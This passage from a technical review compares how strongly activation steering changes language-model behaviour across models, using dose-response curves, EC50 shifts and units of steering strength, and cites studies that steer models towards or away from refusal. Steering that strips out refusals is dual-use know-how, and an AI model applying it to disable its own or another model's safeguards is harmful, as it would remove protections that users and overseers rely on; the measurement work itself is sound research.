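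3. Choose the coefficient at that layer. Measure accuracy on MMLU, on science questions and on a test of common sense, and reject any coefficient that might cost more than the limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of them. "Might" here means that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval falls below the limit. Of the coefficients left, take the one with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if none helps.
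4. Freeze the setting and test it on new questions. It survives if the behavioural gain is reliably above zero and all three capability scores again stay within the limit.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations at each limit.

| Capability limit | Nonzero settings | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
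| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates leave out the combinations where the procedure chose zero. As a share of all 56 combinations, the survivors are 16%, 71% and 77%, so the strict limit is even more restrictive than its 37.5% survival rate implies. Much of this strictness may be due to sampling noise. If steering changes 3% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, the lower end of the confidence interval is about −0.9 points even though the true loss is zero. A harmless intervention can therefore barely pass a 1-point limit, and Raj acknowledges that this may partly explain the low survival rate.

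The behavioural gains averaged 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones, so overfitted settings can't explain the differences between models in the next table. The gains on the new questions are changes in the probability of the intended answer, averaged over every distinct nonzero setting that the procedure chose.

| Model | Distinct settings | Mean gain | Mean gain, random vectors of the same length |
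|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23 | 0.168 | 0.004 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30 | 0.163 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 0.088 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 24 | 0.081 | 0.000 |

When the settings were tuned for each model under the same rules, two of the models moved about twice as far as the other two. This is good evidence that the models differ in efficacy, though several features of the design could still contribute to the gap.

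The averages mix different settings, and 16 of the 24 nonzero settings at the strict limit, where gains tend to be small, came from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. This matters little, because even if all the strict settings had produced no gain, the mix would have created a gap of about 16% between the two pairs of models, and the actual gap is nearly 50%.

The ceiling on probabilities is a more serious concern. If steering shifts the difference between the two answers' logits by 1 in either direction, a model that starts at 0.50 moves by 0.23 both ways. A model that starts at 0.95 rises by 0.03 or falls by 0.08, an average of about 0.05. The same shift would look about a quarter as strong in the more confident model. Some of the results for Llama 3.1 are lopsided in this way. With a vector built from questions about language research, steering lowered sycophancy on similar questions by 0.264 but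 raised it by only 0.023. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would show how much of the twofold gap comes from the models' starting probabilities.

The search also stopped at a coefficient of 2, measured in units of the vectors' average length rather than the stream's length. Where a coefficient of 2 stayed within the capability limit, a larger one might have produced a stronger effect without exceeding it. Raj chose the layer before considering capability, so the search could not select a layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage.

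Steering also evidently damaged the models' writing unequally, even under the same 3-point limit on multiple-choice accuracy. At the settings chosen under that limit, Raj had each model write free text and reran any answer that hit the length cap. Twelve of the 288 sets of answers still contained one that ran past 4,096 tokens without ending, and all twelve came from Llama 3.1. Seven occurred when it was steered away from refusal and five when it was steered towards hallucination.

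### Slopes at equal relative strength

Tuning each model separately hides differences in potency between models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead gave every model the same relative strengths and compared how steeply the models responded. They used seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

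The study draws on a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the five, Yu and colleagues built a vector from about 200 short scenarios and scaled it to length 1. They measured the average length of the residual stream at every layer on 10,000 web documents, then added the vectors in both directions at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 times that length. They measured the effect with a moral questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, weighting each answer by its probability. They summarised the results by the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven points, including the unsteered one.

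A slope is a fair summary only if the points lie close to a line, so Yu and colleagues considered only layers where the line explained at least 90% of the variance, with a positive slope and a p-value of 0.05 or less. At least one layer passed in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, and they chose the passing layer with the steepest response per unit of added length.

In all four Qwen pairs, the base model's slope was two to four times that of the instruction-tuned model, but in Llama and Mistral the instruction-tuned model responded more. The choice of layer may have contributed to this difference. The next table shows the slopes beside the layers that Yu and colleagues list in their capability test.

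| Pair | Change in slope from base to instruction-tuned | Layer, base | Layer, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 to 1.42 | 14 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.13 to 2.62 | 31 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | two- to fourfold fall | 18 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | two- to fourfold fall | 25 | 15 |

Yu and colleagues point out that the slope per unit of relative strength is inflated at deeper layers, where the stream is longer. They avoided this inflation when choosing layers but not when comparing models. In both Qwen pairs in the table, the base model received its vector at a much deeper layer, which would raise its slope even if instruction tuning had changed nothing. In Mistral the bias works against the observed increase, so it can't explain it. But layer 31 is Mistral's last, and a vector that enters there has no later layers to act through, so the two Mistral slopes are hardly comparable.

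In a third Qwen pair, the scoring method evidently failed to capture the instruction-tuned model's answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B scored 26.45% on MMLU before any steering, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although its base version scored 76.25%. The questionnaire scores come from answer-token probabilities in the same way, and both combinations that failed the linearity filter involve the instruction-tuned model.

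Llama-3.1-8B is the cleanest case because the layer and the relative strengths were the same in both versions. Its slope rose by a factor of 3.5. At a relative strength of 0.20, this increases the shift in the questionnaire score from 0.08 to 0.28 points. But base models may be worse at answering questionnaires, which would lower their slopes for reasons unrelated to morality. Yu and colleagues also used the same questionnaire to choose the layers and measure the slopes.

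Even a perfectly measured slope would not say which kind of difference it reflects. When c is far below EC50 and k = 1, the dose-response formula reduces to

r(c) ≈ r0 + (rmax − r0) · c / EC50

so the slope is (rmax − r0)/EC50. Tripling the maximal effect and cutting the EC50 to a third have the same result. The linearity filter makes this worse in one respect, because it favours layers where the curve has not yet begun to bend, and the bend is what would separate potency from efficacy.

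### How much belongs to the data

An older result seems to count against large differences between models. In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured steerability on 40 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat and found that the two models ranked the datasets similarly. The rank correlation was 0.769 when they built and tested the steering vectors with the same kind of prompt, and 0.586 when they used different kinds. They also found high correlations for every pair of models when they added Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

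The correlation is compatible with large differences between models, because it compares rankings and ignores levels. If every dataset steered Qwen half as well as Llama, the correlation would still be 1. A correlation of 0.769 also leaves room for differences in ranking. Its square is 0.59, so about two fifths of the variation in one model's ranks is unrelated to the other's, either because of noise or because some datasets suit one model better. The correlation between the two models was lower, at 0.465, for how erratic steering was from one question to the next.

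Unequal doses across datasets could also have produced some of the agreement between the models. Tan and colleagues did not rescale the vectors in the same-prompt comparison. A dataset whose two answers differ sharply may yield a long vector, and therefore a strong dose, in both models.

Later studies support a modified version of the 2024 reading. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works better when the activation differences from individual examples point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer are well separated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same result for directional agreement across 36 datasets, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 other prompts to test it. These measurements depend on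 both the dataset and the model, because they describe the model's activations on that dataset.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested this more directly in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. Measures of separation still correlated strongly with steerability after they controlled for layer and for dataset. If the dataset alone determined steerability, controlling for it should have left little to predict. Billa compared the same 23 concepts across five sizes of Pythia. The number that passed a threshold on a score designed to predict steering rose from 5 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest. The data stayed the same, so the model must have caused the increase, but a change of four concepts is weak evidence of a trend.

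Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between separation and steering performance was −0.045. But they measured performance by how strongly the steered text showed a trait, not by how much steering had changed it, so a trait that the model already shows would score well even with a useless vector. This weakens the null result as evidence against the other studies. Because the study tested only one model, it also can't separate the model's contribution from the data's.

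A behaviour is also distinct from the dataset used to test it. Bas and Novak found that style and format, such as punctuation, reached some of the highest peak scores. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, similar low-level concepts had consistently lower success rates than more abstract ones. The examples, models and scoring all differed between the two studies, so punctuation may be easy to steer in one set-up and not in another.

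To measure how much of the variation in steerability comes from the model, the dataset and the fit between them, researchers need to test the same datasets on several models, tune settings on held-out data and repeat the experiment enough to estimate the noise. Raj's experiment already meets most of these requirements, with seven behaviours and identical question splits in all four models. Breaking down its gains by model and behaviour, in logits instead of probabilities, would directly test the 2024 claim.

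## The view that one setting cannot show what differs

The first two views disagree about how many differences remain after calibration. On the third view, a difference measured at one setting supports neither side, because it can reflect either potency or efficacy. The same is true of the slopes that Yu and colleagues compared.

Suppose three models respond to steering along the same kind of S-shaped curve, with k = 2. The reference model has an EC50 of 0.10 and a maximal effect of 80 percentage points. Steering is less potent in the second model, which has the same maximal effect but an EC50 of 0.173. The third model has the same EC50 as the reference model but a maximal effect of only 40 percentage points.

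| Relative strength | Reference model | Less potent model | Model with a lower maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 64 | 46 | 32 |
| 0.40 | 75 | 67 | 38 |

At a steering strength of 0.10, both of the other models show half the reference model's effect. Stronger steering brings the less potent model close to the reference, but the third model stays at half at every higher strength. A single measurement at 0.10 fits both a model that needs stronger steering and one with a lower maximum effect, just as several circuits can account for one behaviour.

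The argument is strongest against comparisons that use the same strength for every model. It is weaker against reversals of sign and against Raj's gains, which came from a search for each model's largest tolerable effect.

### A constant that changed with the dose

The best-documented example is *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026), whose author revised its main claim. The study tested whether steering has the same effect when a model works as an agent as it does in chat. The agent used the ReAct format, in which a model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before it answers. The request, model, steering vector and layer were the same in both settings. This avoids most of the calibration problems that arise when comparing different models, because a coefficient of 16 adds the same vector to the same network both times.

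The steering changed how often the model refused requests. Pinto divided the effect in the agent by the effect in chat:

T = Δ_agent / Δ_chat

A ratio of 2 means steering had twice as much effect in the agent as in chat. For each model, Pinto picked strengths that changed the refusal rate in chat by roughly 25 to 60 points, and compared the areas under the two dose-response curves over those strengths. Qwen2-7B had only one usable strength, so its ratio comes from that one.

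| Model | Coefficients used | T | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80, 88 | 2.00 | 1.68 to 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12, 20 | 1.41 | 1.14 to 1.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 12 | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 14, 18 | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.55 |
| Starling-7B | 6, 7, 8 | 1.14 | 0.92 to 1.43 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 8, 9, 11 | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

Pinto concluded that each model has its own factor for how steering carries over from chat to agent use. The procedure was careful by the standards of the field, since it roughly matched the models on steering's effect in chat and compared each vector with random vectors of the same length. But the steering strengths are close together, and the two used for Gemma differ by only 10%.

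Another table in the same version shows how much the choice of steering strength mattered. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B away from refusal with a coefficient of 8, the refusal rate changed by 12.3 points in chat and 31.3 in the agent, so the agent's change was 2.5 times the chat change. At 16 the ratio was 1.45, and at 32 it was 0.92. Part of this decline occurs because steering can't remove more refusals than the model makes. Without steering, the model refused 72% of the requests in chat and 61% as an agent, so removing every refusal would give a ratio of 61/72, or 0.85, even if the agent had responded to much weaker steering than the chat model did.

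Pinto has since replaced the paper with a version based on wider sweeps of at least five strengths, which span a fourfold range and bracket the midpoint of both curves. The new version covers eight conditions in six models, and each condition is one model steered either towards refusal or away from it. In every condition that Pinto could score, T was above 1 at one strength and below 1 at another. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108. Depending on the strength used, a researcher could have reported that steering nearly stops working when this model acts as an agent, or that it works slightly better.

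The first study's data could not have settled the question. Pinto went through all 349,843 records and found 25 combinations of model, direction and layer with several strengths in both settings, but only one of these met the new rule for sweeps.

The replacement also withdraws the statement that the ratios had "no universal sign", since all of them were positive. Yi's ratio of 0.43 meant that steering was weaker in the agent, not reversed.

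### Measuring how far the curve moves

In place of the ratio, Pinto fitted a curve to each setting and took the difference between the two midpoints:

dEC50 = EC50_agent − EC50_chat

A negative value means that steering is more potent in the agent. This difference is in raw coefficients, so its size depends on the model's own scale. In Gemma-3-12B it was −886, and in Qwen2.5-7B, steered towards refusal, it was −12.4. The first number is about 70 times the second, but Gemma also started from a far higher EC50. Pinto therefore also reports the shift in logarithmic form:

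Λ = ln(EC50_agent / EC50_chat)

Λ was −0.48 in Gemma and −0.47 in Qwen. Since e^−0.48 is 0.62, both models needed about 38% less strength as agents, with Gemma falling from about 2,320 to about 1,430 and Qwen from about 33 to 21. The difference between the models, which looks enormous in raw units, disappears in Λ. Multiplying every coefficient in one model by a constant would change dEC50 but not Λ, because the constant cancels in the ratio.

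Other differences remained. The next table gives Pinto's 95% intervals for the raw shift in the other five conditions that passed the validity checks.

| Model | Direction of steering | Shift in EC50, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | towards refusal | +0.78 to +1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | towards refusal | −1.30 to +0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | towards refusal | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | away from refusal | −15.8 to −4.6 |
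| OLMo-2-7B | away from refusal | −7.9 to −3.2 |

Llama needed more strength as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo and Gemma needed less. Llama's increase was roughly 16% to 27% of its chat EC50 of about 4.8. These opposite shifts support the view that models still differ after calibration. The ratio was misleading, however, because a shift of about a fifth produced values of T that span a factor of 16.

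Because Llama shifted in the opposite direction, Pinto could test more directly whether T can show what differs. Pinto compared Llama's ratio at each strength with the ratios from conditions where the EC50 fell. The intervals overlapped in 9 of 80 comparisons, and both intervals were narrow in 5 of those 9. The same ratio can therefore occur whether potency increases or decreases. All nine cases involve Llama, so they don't establish how often this happens.

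#### A fit that went past the collapse

Sweeps have their own risk, as one discarded condition shows. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal, the fitted curves gave an EC50 shift of +20.4. A simpler estimate, which finds where the measured responses cross the halfway level without assuming a curve, gave −3.6.

The sweep went past the strength at which the model stopped writing coherent text. At a coefficient of 43, none of the 200 chat answers was coherent, so the chat curve had no point there, but the agent's curve did because two of the agent's answers were coherent. Two answers were too few to estimate the point's uncertainty, so the software assigned it the smallest uncertainty allowed, which gave the point the greatest possible weight.

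Pinto excluded the condition from the conclusions. If it had stayed in at +20.4, it would have looked like a second case of an agent needing more strength than the chat model, with a much larger difference than Llama's. The −3.6 is not a corrected estimate, because Pinto chose the check after seeing the problem.

### How far the results support the view

The view rests on arithmetic, so T would be ambiguous even if every number in Pinto's study were wrong. The data matter for a different claim, that whole curves can show what differs, but they support it less firmly than the arithmetic supports the view.

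To test whether the two settings differ in potency or efficacy, Pinto fitted two equally complex models to each pair of curves. One moved the curve sideways, as a change in potency would, and the other stretched it vertically, as a change in efficacy would. The sideways model fitted better in all five conditions. Pinto then dropped the strengths at which the steering vector separated chat from agent no better than random vectors did. In Qwen2.5-7B, steered away from refusal, the sideways model's advantage fell from 24.8 to 0.2 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing fits. In OLMo, the advantage fell from 46.4 to −11.9, with an interval that includes zero (−33.4 to +6.6). So in two of the five conditions, even a full sweep could not distinguish potency from efficacy once the least trustworthy strengths were dropped.

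Efficacy is still largely unmeasured. The fitted maxima were similar in chat and agent, but when steering removes refusals, the maximum is the point where few or no refusals remain. In four of ten curves, the largest usable effect lay beyond the range Pinto could measure.

The shape of the curve is another weak point. Pinto had committed to a four-parameter logistic curve, a standard S-shape with free upper and lower limits. It fit best in only one of five conditions, and changing the form altered the size of the shift by up to a factor of three. Pinto therefore defends the direction of the shifts but not their size. The direction is also uncertain in the most important case, Llama, which is the only model that shifted in the positive direction. With the strengths above the validity limit removed, Llama's shift stayed positive but its interval included zero.

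Pinto also tried to forecast each model's shift from internal measurements made before the model generated any text. Predicting each of four models from the other three gave an average error of 0.28, compared with 9.39 for guessing the average shift. Pinto then made an advance prediction for a model family that had not been swept, and it failed. The low error had also depended on one version of the measurement, and every version that Pinto considered defensible did worse than guessing the average. The close fit to four data points was therefore poor evidence that anyone understood why the models differ.

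The study has one author and covers one main behaviour in six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The chat and agent settings also differed in more than format, because only the chat prompt contained an instruction that encouraged compliance. An independent group could repeat the central comparison fairly easily, ideally starting with Llama.

### Whether an EC50 can be compared between models

Comparing EC50s instead of single effects reduces the problem but leaves it in another form, because half of the maximum can be a different effect in each model. In the example at the start of this section, the reference model and the model with a lower maximum have the same EC50, but at that strength the reference model has moved by 40 points and the other by 20.

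Cancer researchers have met this difficulty on a large scale. *Integrating heterogeneous drug sensitivity data from cancer pharmacogenomic studies* describes two major projects that recorded the concentration at which a drug cut cell growth by an absolute 50%. This measure works for drugs that kill all the cells at high doses. Some newer drugs only slow growth, and their effect levels off well below 100%. A curve with a free maximum fits their data better, but "half" then means half of each drug's own maximum effect, which differs between drugs. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* advises that absolute doses are usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes. Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, so a researcher could report the strength at which each model refuses half of the requests, and state when a model never reaches that level.

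Even with equal maxima, one number summarises the comparison only if the curves are equally steep. Take two models with an EC50 of 0.10, one with k = 2 and the other with k = 4. The first reaches a quarter of its maximum at 0.058 and the second at 0.076, so the first looks more potent. The order reverses at three quarters of the maximum, which the first reaches at 0.173 and the second at 0.132. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* explains that two curves of this kind have a constant potency ratio only if they share both their maximum and their steepness. Laboratories that calibrate medicines check this condition first. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, the analysts estimated a relative potency only after showing that the two curves were parallel.

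Pinto also tested whether the agent's curve was the chat curve moved sideways by a fixed amount. It was not, so the shift at the midpoint isn't the shift at every level. But this test appears to use raw coefficients. If an agent needed 38% less strength at every level, the raw shift would be larger at the top of the curve than at the bottom, and the test would reject a fixed shift even though the potency ratio was constant. The pharmacological check, which uses a logarithmic axis, would be more useful.

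An EC50 also depends on where the model starts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompts and steering both change how strongly a model favours a behaviour, and that their effects add up in log-odds. In its simplest form, the account gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + sα

Here p is the probability of the behaviour, b is its log-odds without steering, and s is the amount each unit of steering strength adds to the log-odds. The probability reaches 50% at a strength of α = −b/s. Suppose s = 1 in two models, but b is −6 in one and −3 in the other. At a strength of 3, the behaviour appears in 5% of the first model's answers and 50% of the second's. The first model reaches 50% at a strength of 6, twice as high, although each unit adds the same amount to the log-odds in both.

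Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes-or-no questions about personality and up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a compatible result theoretically. In their simplified model, the probability of a concept follows an S-curve as steering strength changes. The curve depends on the prompt, so the same vector can reach its midpoint at different strengths in different contexts.

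The first version of Pinto's paper tested whether such a difference in starting points could explain the gap between chat and agent. For Qwen2.5-7B, steered away from refusal with a coefficient of 16, the additive account predicted an effect of 32.9 points in the agent, and Pinto measured 48.0. For steering towards refusal, the prediction was 25 points and the result was 92. This second result is weaker evidence against the additive account than it appears. The unsteered model refused none of the 159 requests in either setting, so Pinto treated the two starting points as equal. But true refusal rates of 0.5% and 0.014% would both often give zero refusals in 159 requests, and they are far enough apart in log-odds to produce the whole gap. The additive account also fitted the results for sycophancy. Starting points probably explain some shifts in EC50 and not others, so papers should report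 the unsteered rate beside every EC50.

Comparing models also requires a common unit of strength, except with Λ, which compares each model only with itself. Pinto's raw EC50s differed by a factor of up to 479. Dividing them by the length of the residual stream reduced the spread to a factor of 2.7 across the first five conditions, but adding Gemma-3-12B raised it to 21.7. Gemma may need a much larger relative push than the other models, its steering vector may be poor, or the length of the stream may be the wrong thing to divide by.

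## What unit makes intervention strength comparable

The spread left in Pinto's EC50s after dividing by stream length is a difference between models only if stream length was the right divisor. The three views disagree here, because nobody can claim that a difference disappears or survives "at matched strength" without specifying what they matched.

Researchers measure intervention strength in at least seven units. In the table, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, h and h′ are the stream before and after steering, μ₊ and μ₀ are the average streams on concept and neutral inputs, and p₀ and p_α are the next-token probabilities without and with steering.

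| Unit | Strength | Two models match when |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | α | the coefficients are equal |
| Fraction of stream length | ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖ | the additions are equally long relative to the stream |
| Multiple of the natural contrast | ‖αv‖ / ‖μ₊ − μ₀‖ | the additions cover the same share of the distance from neutral to concept inputs |
| Angle of rotation | arccos(h·h′ / ‖h‖‖h′‖) | the stream turns by the same angle |
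| Concept score | h′·v̂ / ‖h′‖ | the stream ends up equally aligned with the vector |
| Change in output | average KL(p₀ ‖ p_α) | next-token probabilities shift equally |
| Behavioural effect | smallest α with an effect of at least τ | the behaviour changes equally |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p₀ · log(p₀/p_α) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when steering does not change the next-token distribution, and it grows as the steered and unsteered distributions become more different.

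For one vector at one layer of one model, a researcher can convert any of these units into the others, at least while the effect still rises with strength, so the choice of unit only relabels the axis. But the conversion rates differ between models, so strengths that are equal in one unit can be unequal in another.

### Coefficients, stream lengths and natural contrasts

The raw coefficient is easy to report and reproduce, but a gap between two coefficients is hard to interpret. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which steers style and emotion with SAE features, used coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to a convention about the length of the feature vectors. But its formula divides each feature vector by its own length before multiplying by the coefficient, so the added vector's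 length equals the coefficient in both models. The convention therefore can't explain the gap, and a likelier cause is that Gemma's residual stream vectors are longer.

The best argument for measuring strength as a fraction of stream length comes from layer normalisation. Each transformer layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so if the stream and the added vector both become ten times as long, the layer receives the same input as before. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports this fraction beside its raw coefficients, and Wu and colleagues hold that it makes interventions comparable across model sizes. But the argument establishes this only for models that are rescaled copies of each other, like A and B in the first section. Two models that store information differently may still respond differently to an added vector a tenth as long as the stream.

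The fraction also needs a typical length to divide by. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the stream at the last token of each prompt. In four models, the standard deviation of its length within a layer was only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean, so one average per layer works well. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that length varied much more in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen at most layers. In such a model, a fixed addition is large relative to the stream for some inputs and small for others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids this by scaling the addition to each token's own length.

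*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) uses the natural contrast as its unit. The study steers Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to make it more likely to call earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. The steering vector is the average stream for frightening scenes minus the average for neutral ones, and its length is the unit. At layers 22 to 24, the streams were about 244 to 391 long and the vectors 33 to 59, so a coefficient of 1 would give a push about seven times as large if the unit were the stream length instead. Zhou chose the contrast because a push of a full stream length would go far beyond any difference in the data and produce degenerate text.

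That is a good reason to avoid a coefficient of 1 in stream lengths, but not to avoid the unit itself. Zhou settled on half a contrast, which is about 0.07 of the stream's length, and could have found the same setting in either unit. The sevenfold ratio of stream length to contrast length causes trouble only when a second model has a different ratio. If the second model's streams were three and a half times as long as its contrasts, an intervention at the same fraction of stream length would be twice as many contrasts in the first model as in the second.

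Measuring strength in contrasts ties it to a difference that occurs in the model without steering, since adding one contrast moves the average neutral input to where the average frightening input lies. The same strength can still have different effects, even within one model. Zhou rejected any strength that lowered the model's accuracy too far when naming emotions in images, or that made it give one answer nearly all the time. Half a contrast passed for fear and happiness, but no tested strength passed for sadness, and every positive one made the model call at least 98% of the images sad. A full contrast of fear cut accuracy from 0.611 to 0.339, so a change as large as a natural one can still put the model in an unnatural state. *Rule vs. Consequence* tests directly whether the steered state is natural. At its strongest setting, 94.2% of the stream's coordinates stayed within three standard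 deviations of their unsteered averages, and the paper concludes that the stream remained in its usual range. But if the coordinates were normally distributed, 99.7% would stay within that range without steering, so roughly twenty times as many fell outside it as expected.

The length of a contrast also depends on how well the examples agree. If the differences between paired examples all have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with one another, the mean of many of them has a length of about √ρ. A dataset with ρ = 0.64 gives a length of 0.8 and one with ρ = 0.09 gives 0.3, so a push of "one contrast" would be 2.7 times as strong in the first. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering works better when the examples agree in direction, and this difference in length could partly explain why. The paper measures steerability as the effect per multiple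 of the steering vector, so if the vectors aren't rescaled, datasets with better agreement also receive stronger pushes.

### A few very large activations

In many models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations in the middle layers of ten models. They studied how this misleads evaluations of SAEs and did not test steering, so any implication for units of steering strength is an inference.

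Suppose one token in a hundred has a stream 50 times as long as the rest. These tokens raise the mean length by about half and the root-mean-square length fivefold, but leave the median almost unchanged. They also account for about 96% of the variance. A researcher who divided by the root-mean-square length would report a relative strength one fifth of what ordinary tokens actually receive.

Leaving out the first token is a common remedy, but it doesn't work equally well in all models. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the share remained 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Applying the same rule to both models could create a difference between them. The median length at the last prompt token seems safer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it in five models and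 reports that it differed from the mean by only about 1% at the steered layers. Together with the narrow spread that Dalili and colleagues found, this suggests that outlier tokens do little harm when researchers measure length at the last token, though they could do a lot when researchers average over whole texts.

Taking the median doesn't help if the large values occur in every token. One direction that carries little information could then make up most of the stream's length everywhere, and a push that is small relative to the whole stream could be large relative to the part that carries most of the information.

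### Angle and concept score

Adding a vector to the stream changes both the stream's direction and its length. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, a relative strength of 0.1 turns the stream by 6 degrees, 0.5 by 27 degrees, 1 by 45 degrees and 4 by 76 degrees. The angle is almost proportional to relative strength at low strengths and levels off towards 90 degrees at high ones.

The stream's starting direction also matters. Suppose two models' streams have cosines of +0.3 and −0.3 with their steering vectors, and each stream has a steering vector half its length added to it. The first stream turns by 23 degrees and ends with a concept score of 0.64, while the second turns by 29 degrees but ends with a score of only 0.21. Although the relative strength was equal, the second model received the stronger intervention when measured by angle, and the first did when measured by concept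 score.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether direction or length does the work in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from the stream. Classifiers that saw only the stream's direction did almost as well as those that saw all of it, and classifiers that saw only its length did little better than chance. They then steered with direction and length under separate control:

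h′ = β‖h‖ · (γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) · u)

Here γ is the concept score after steering, u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to v̂, and β multiplies the original length. With γ fixed, changing β from 0.9 to 1.2 had little effect on the behaviour but a large effect on fluency. At strong settings, a modest increase in length lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. At γ = 0.7, perplexity was always lowest at β = 1.2, the largest value tested, so the best β may be higher.

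Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that forcing a concept into a stream of fixed length leaves less capacity for everything else. That explanation is incomplete because layer normalisation rescales the next layer's input, so the layer receives the same vector whether β is 1 or 1.2. The extra length can matter only by making what later layers add to the stream relatively smaller. Whatever the reason, two models can have the same concept score and very different fluency, so the score is a poor unit for finding the highest tolerated strength unless the length is also reported.

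### Why the same push has different effects in different texts

The units considered so far, apart from the last two in the table, measure how steering changes the stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, derived how it changes the output. Their result explains why interventions that change the stream by the same amount can have different effects on the output.

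The derivation rests on strong assumptions. Every concept is a separate set of tokens, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. How likely a token is to come next depends only on whether it belongs to the context's concept. The model is a single matrix applied to one freely chosen vector per context, with no attention, later layers or normalisation, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Steering then changes the probability of each token z as follows:

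p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the concept minus its average in contexts that don't. The ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1.

Because of the rescaling, a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises that average. Sooner or later the average overtakes every token except those with the highest M. Most tokens that belong to the target concept therefore rise, peak and fall, as in this made-up example with three tokens:

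| Strength α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 17% |
| 3 | 84% | 13% | 3% |

The middle token peaks at a strength of 1.39. In a context where the three tokens start at 20%, 15% and 65%, the average M is higher from the start, and the same token peaks at 0.59. A researcher who measured that token at a strength of 1 would find a gain of 11 points in the first context and 1 point in the second, with the same model, vector and strength. The choice of readout explains part of this difference. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, so measuring the whole concept is safer than measuring a single word.

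For real transformers, they derive only what happens at very large strengths. The final scores for all tokens are

y(α) = W · LN(h + αv + R(α))

where LN is the last normalisation, W turns the stream into token scores, and R(α) is the change in what later layers add because of the steering. Later layers normalise their inputs, so R(α) stays within bounds while αv keeps growing. Eventually the last normalisation receives little except αv and shrinks it to standard length. The output approaches W · LN(v), which depends on neither the prompt nor α, so doubling a very large coefficient changes almost nothing. Raw coefficients and fractions of stream length keep increasing in this range although the dose has in effect stopped.

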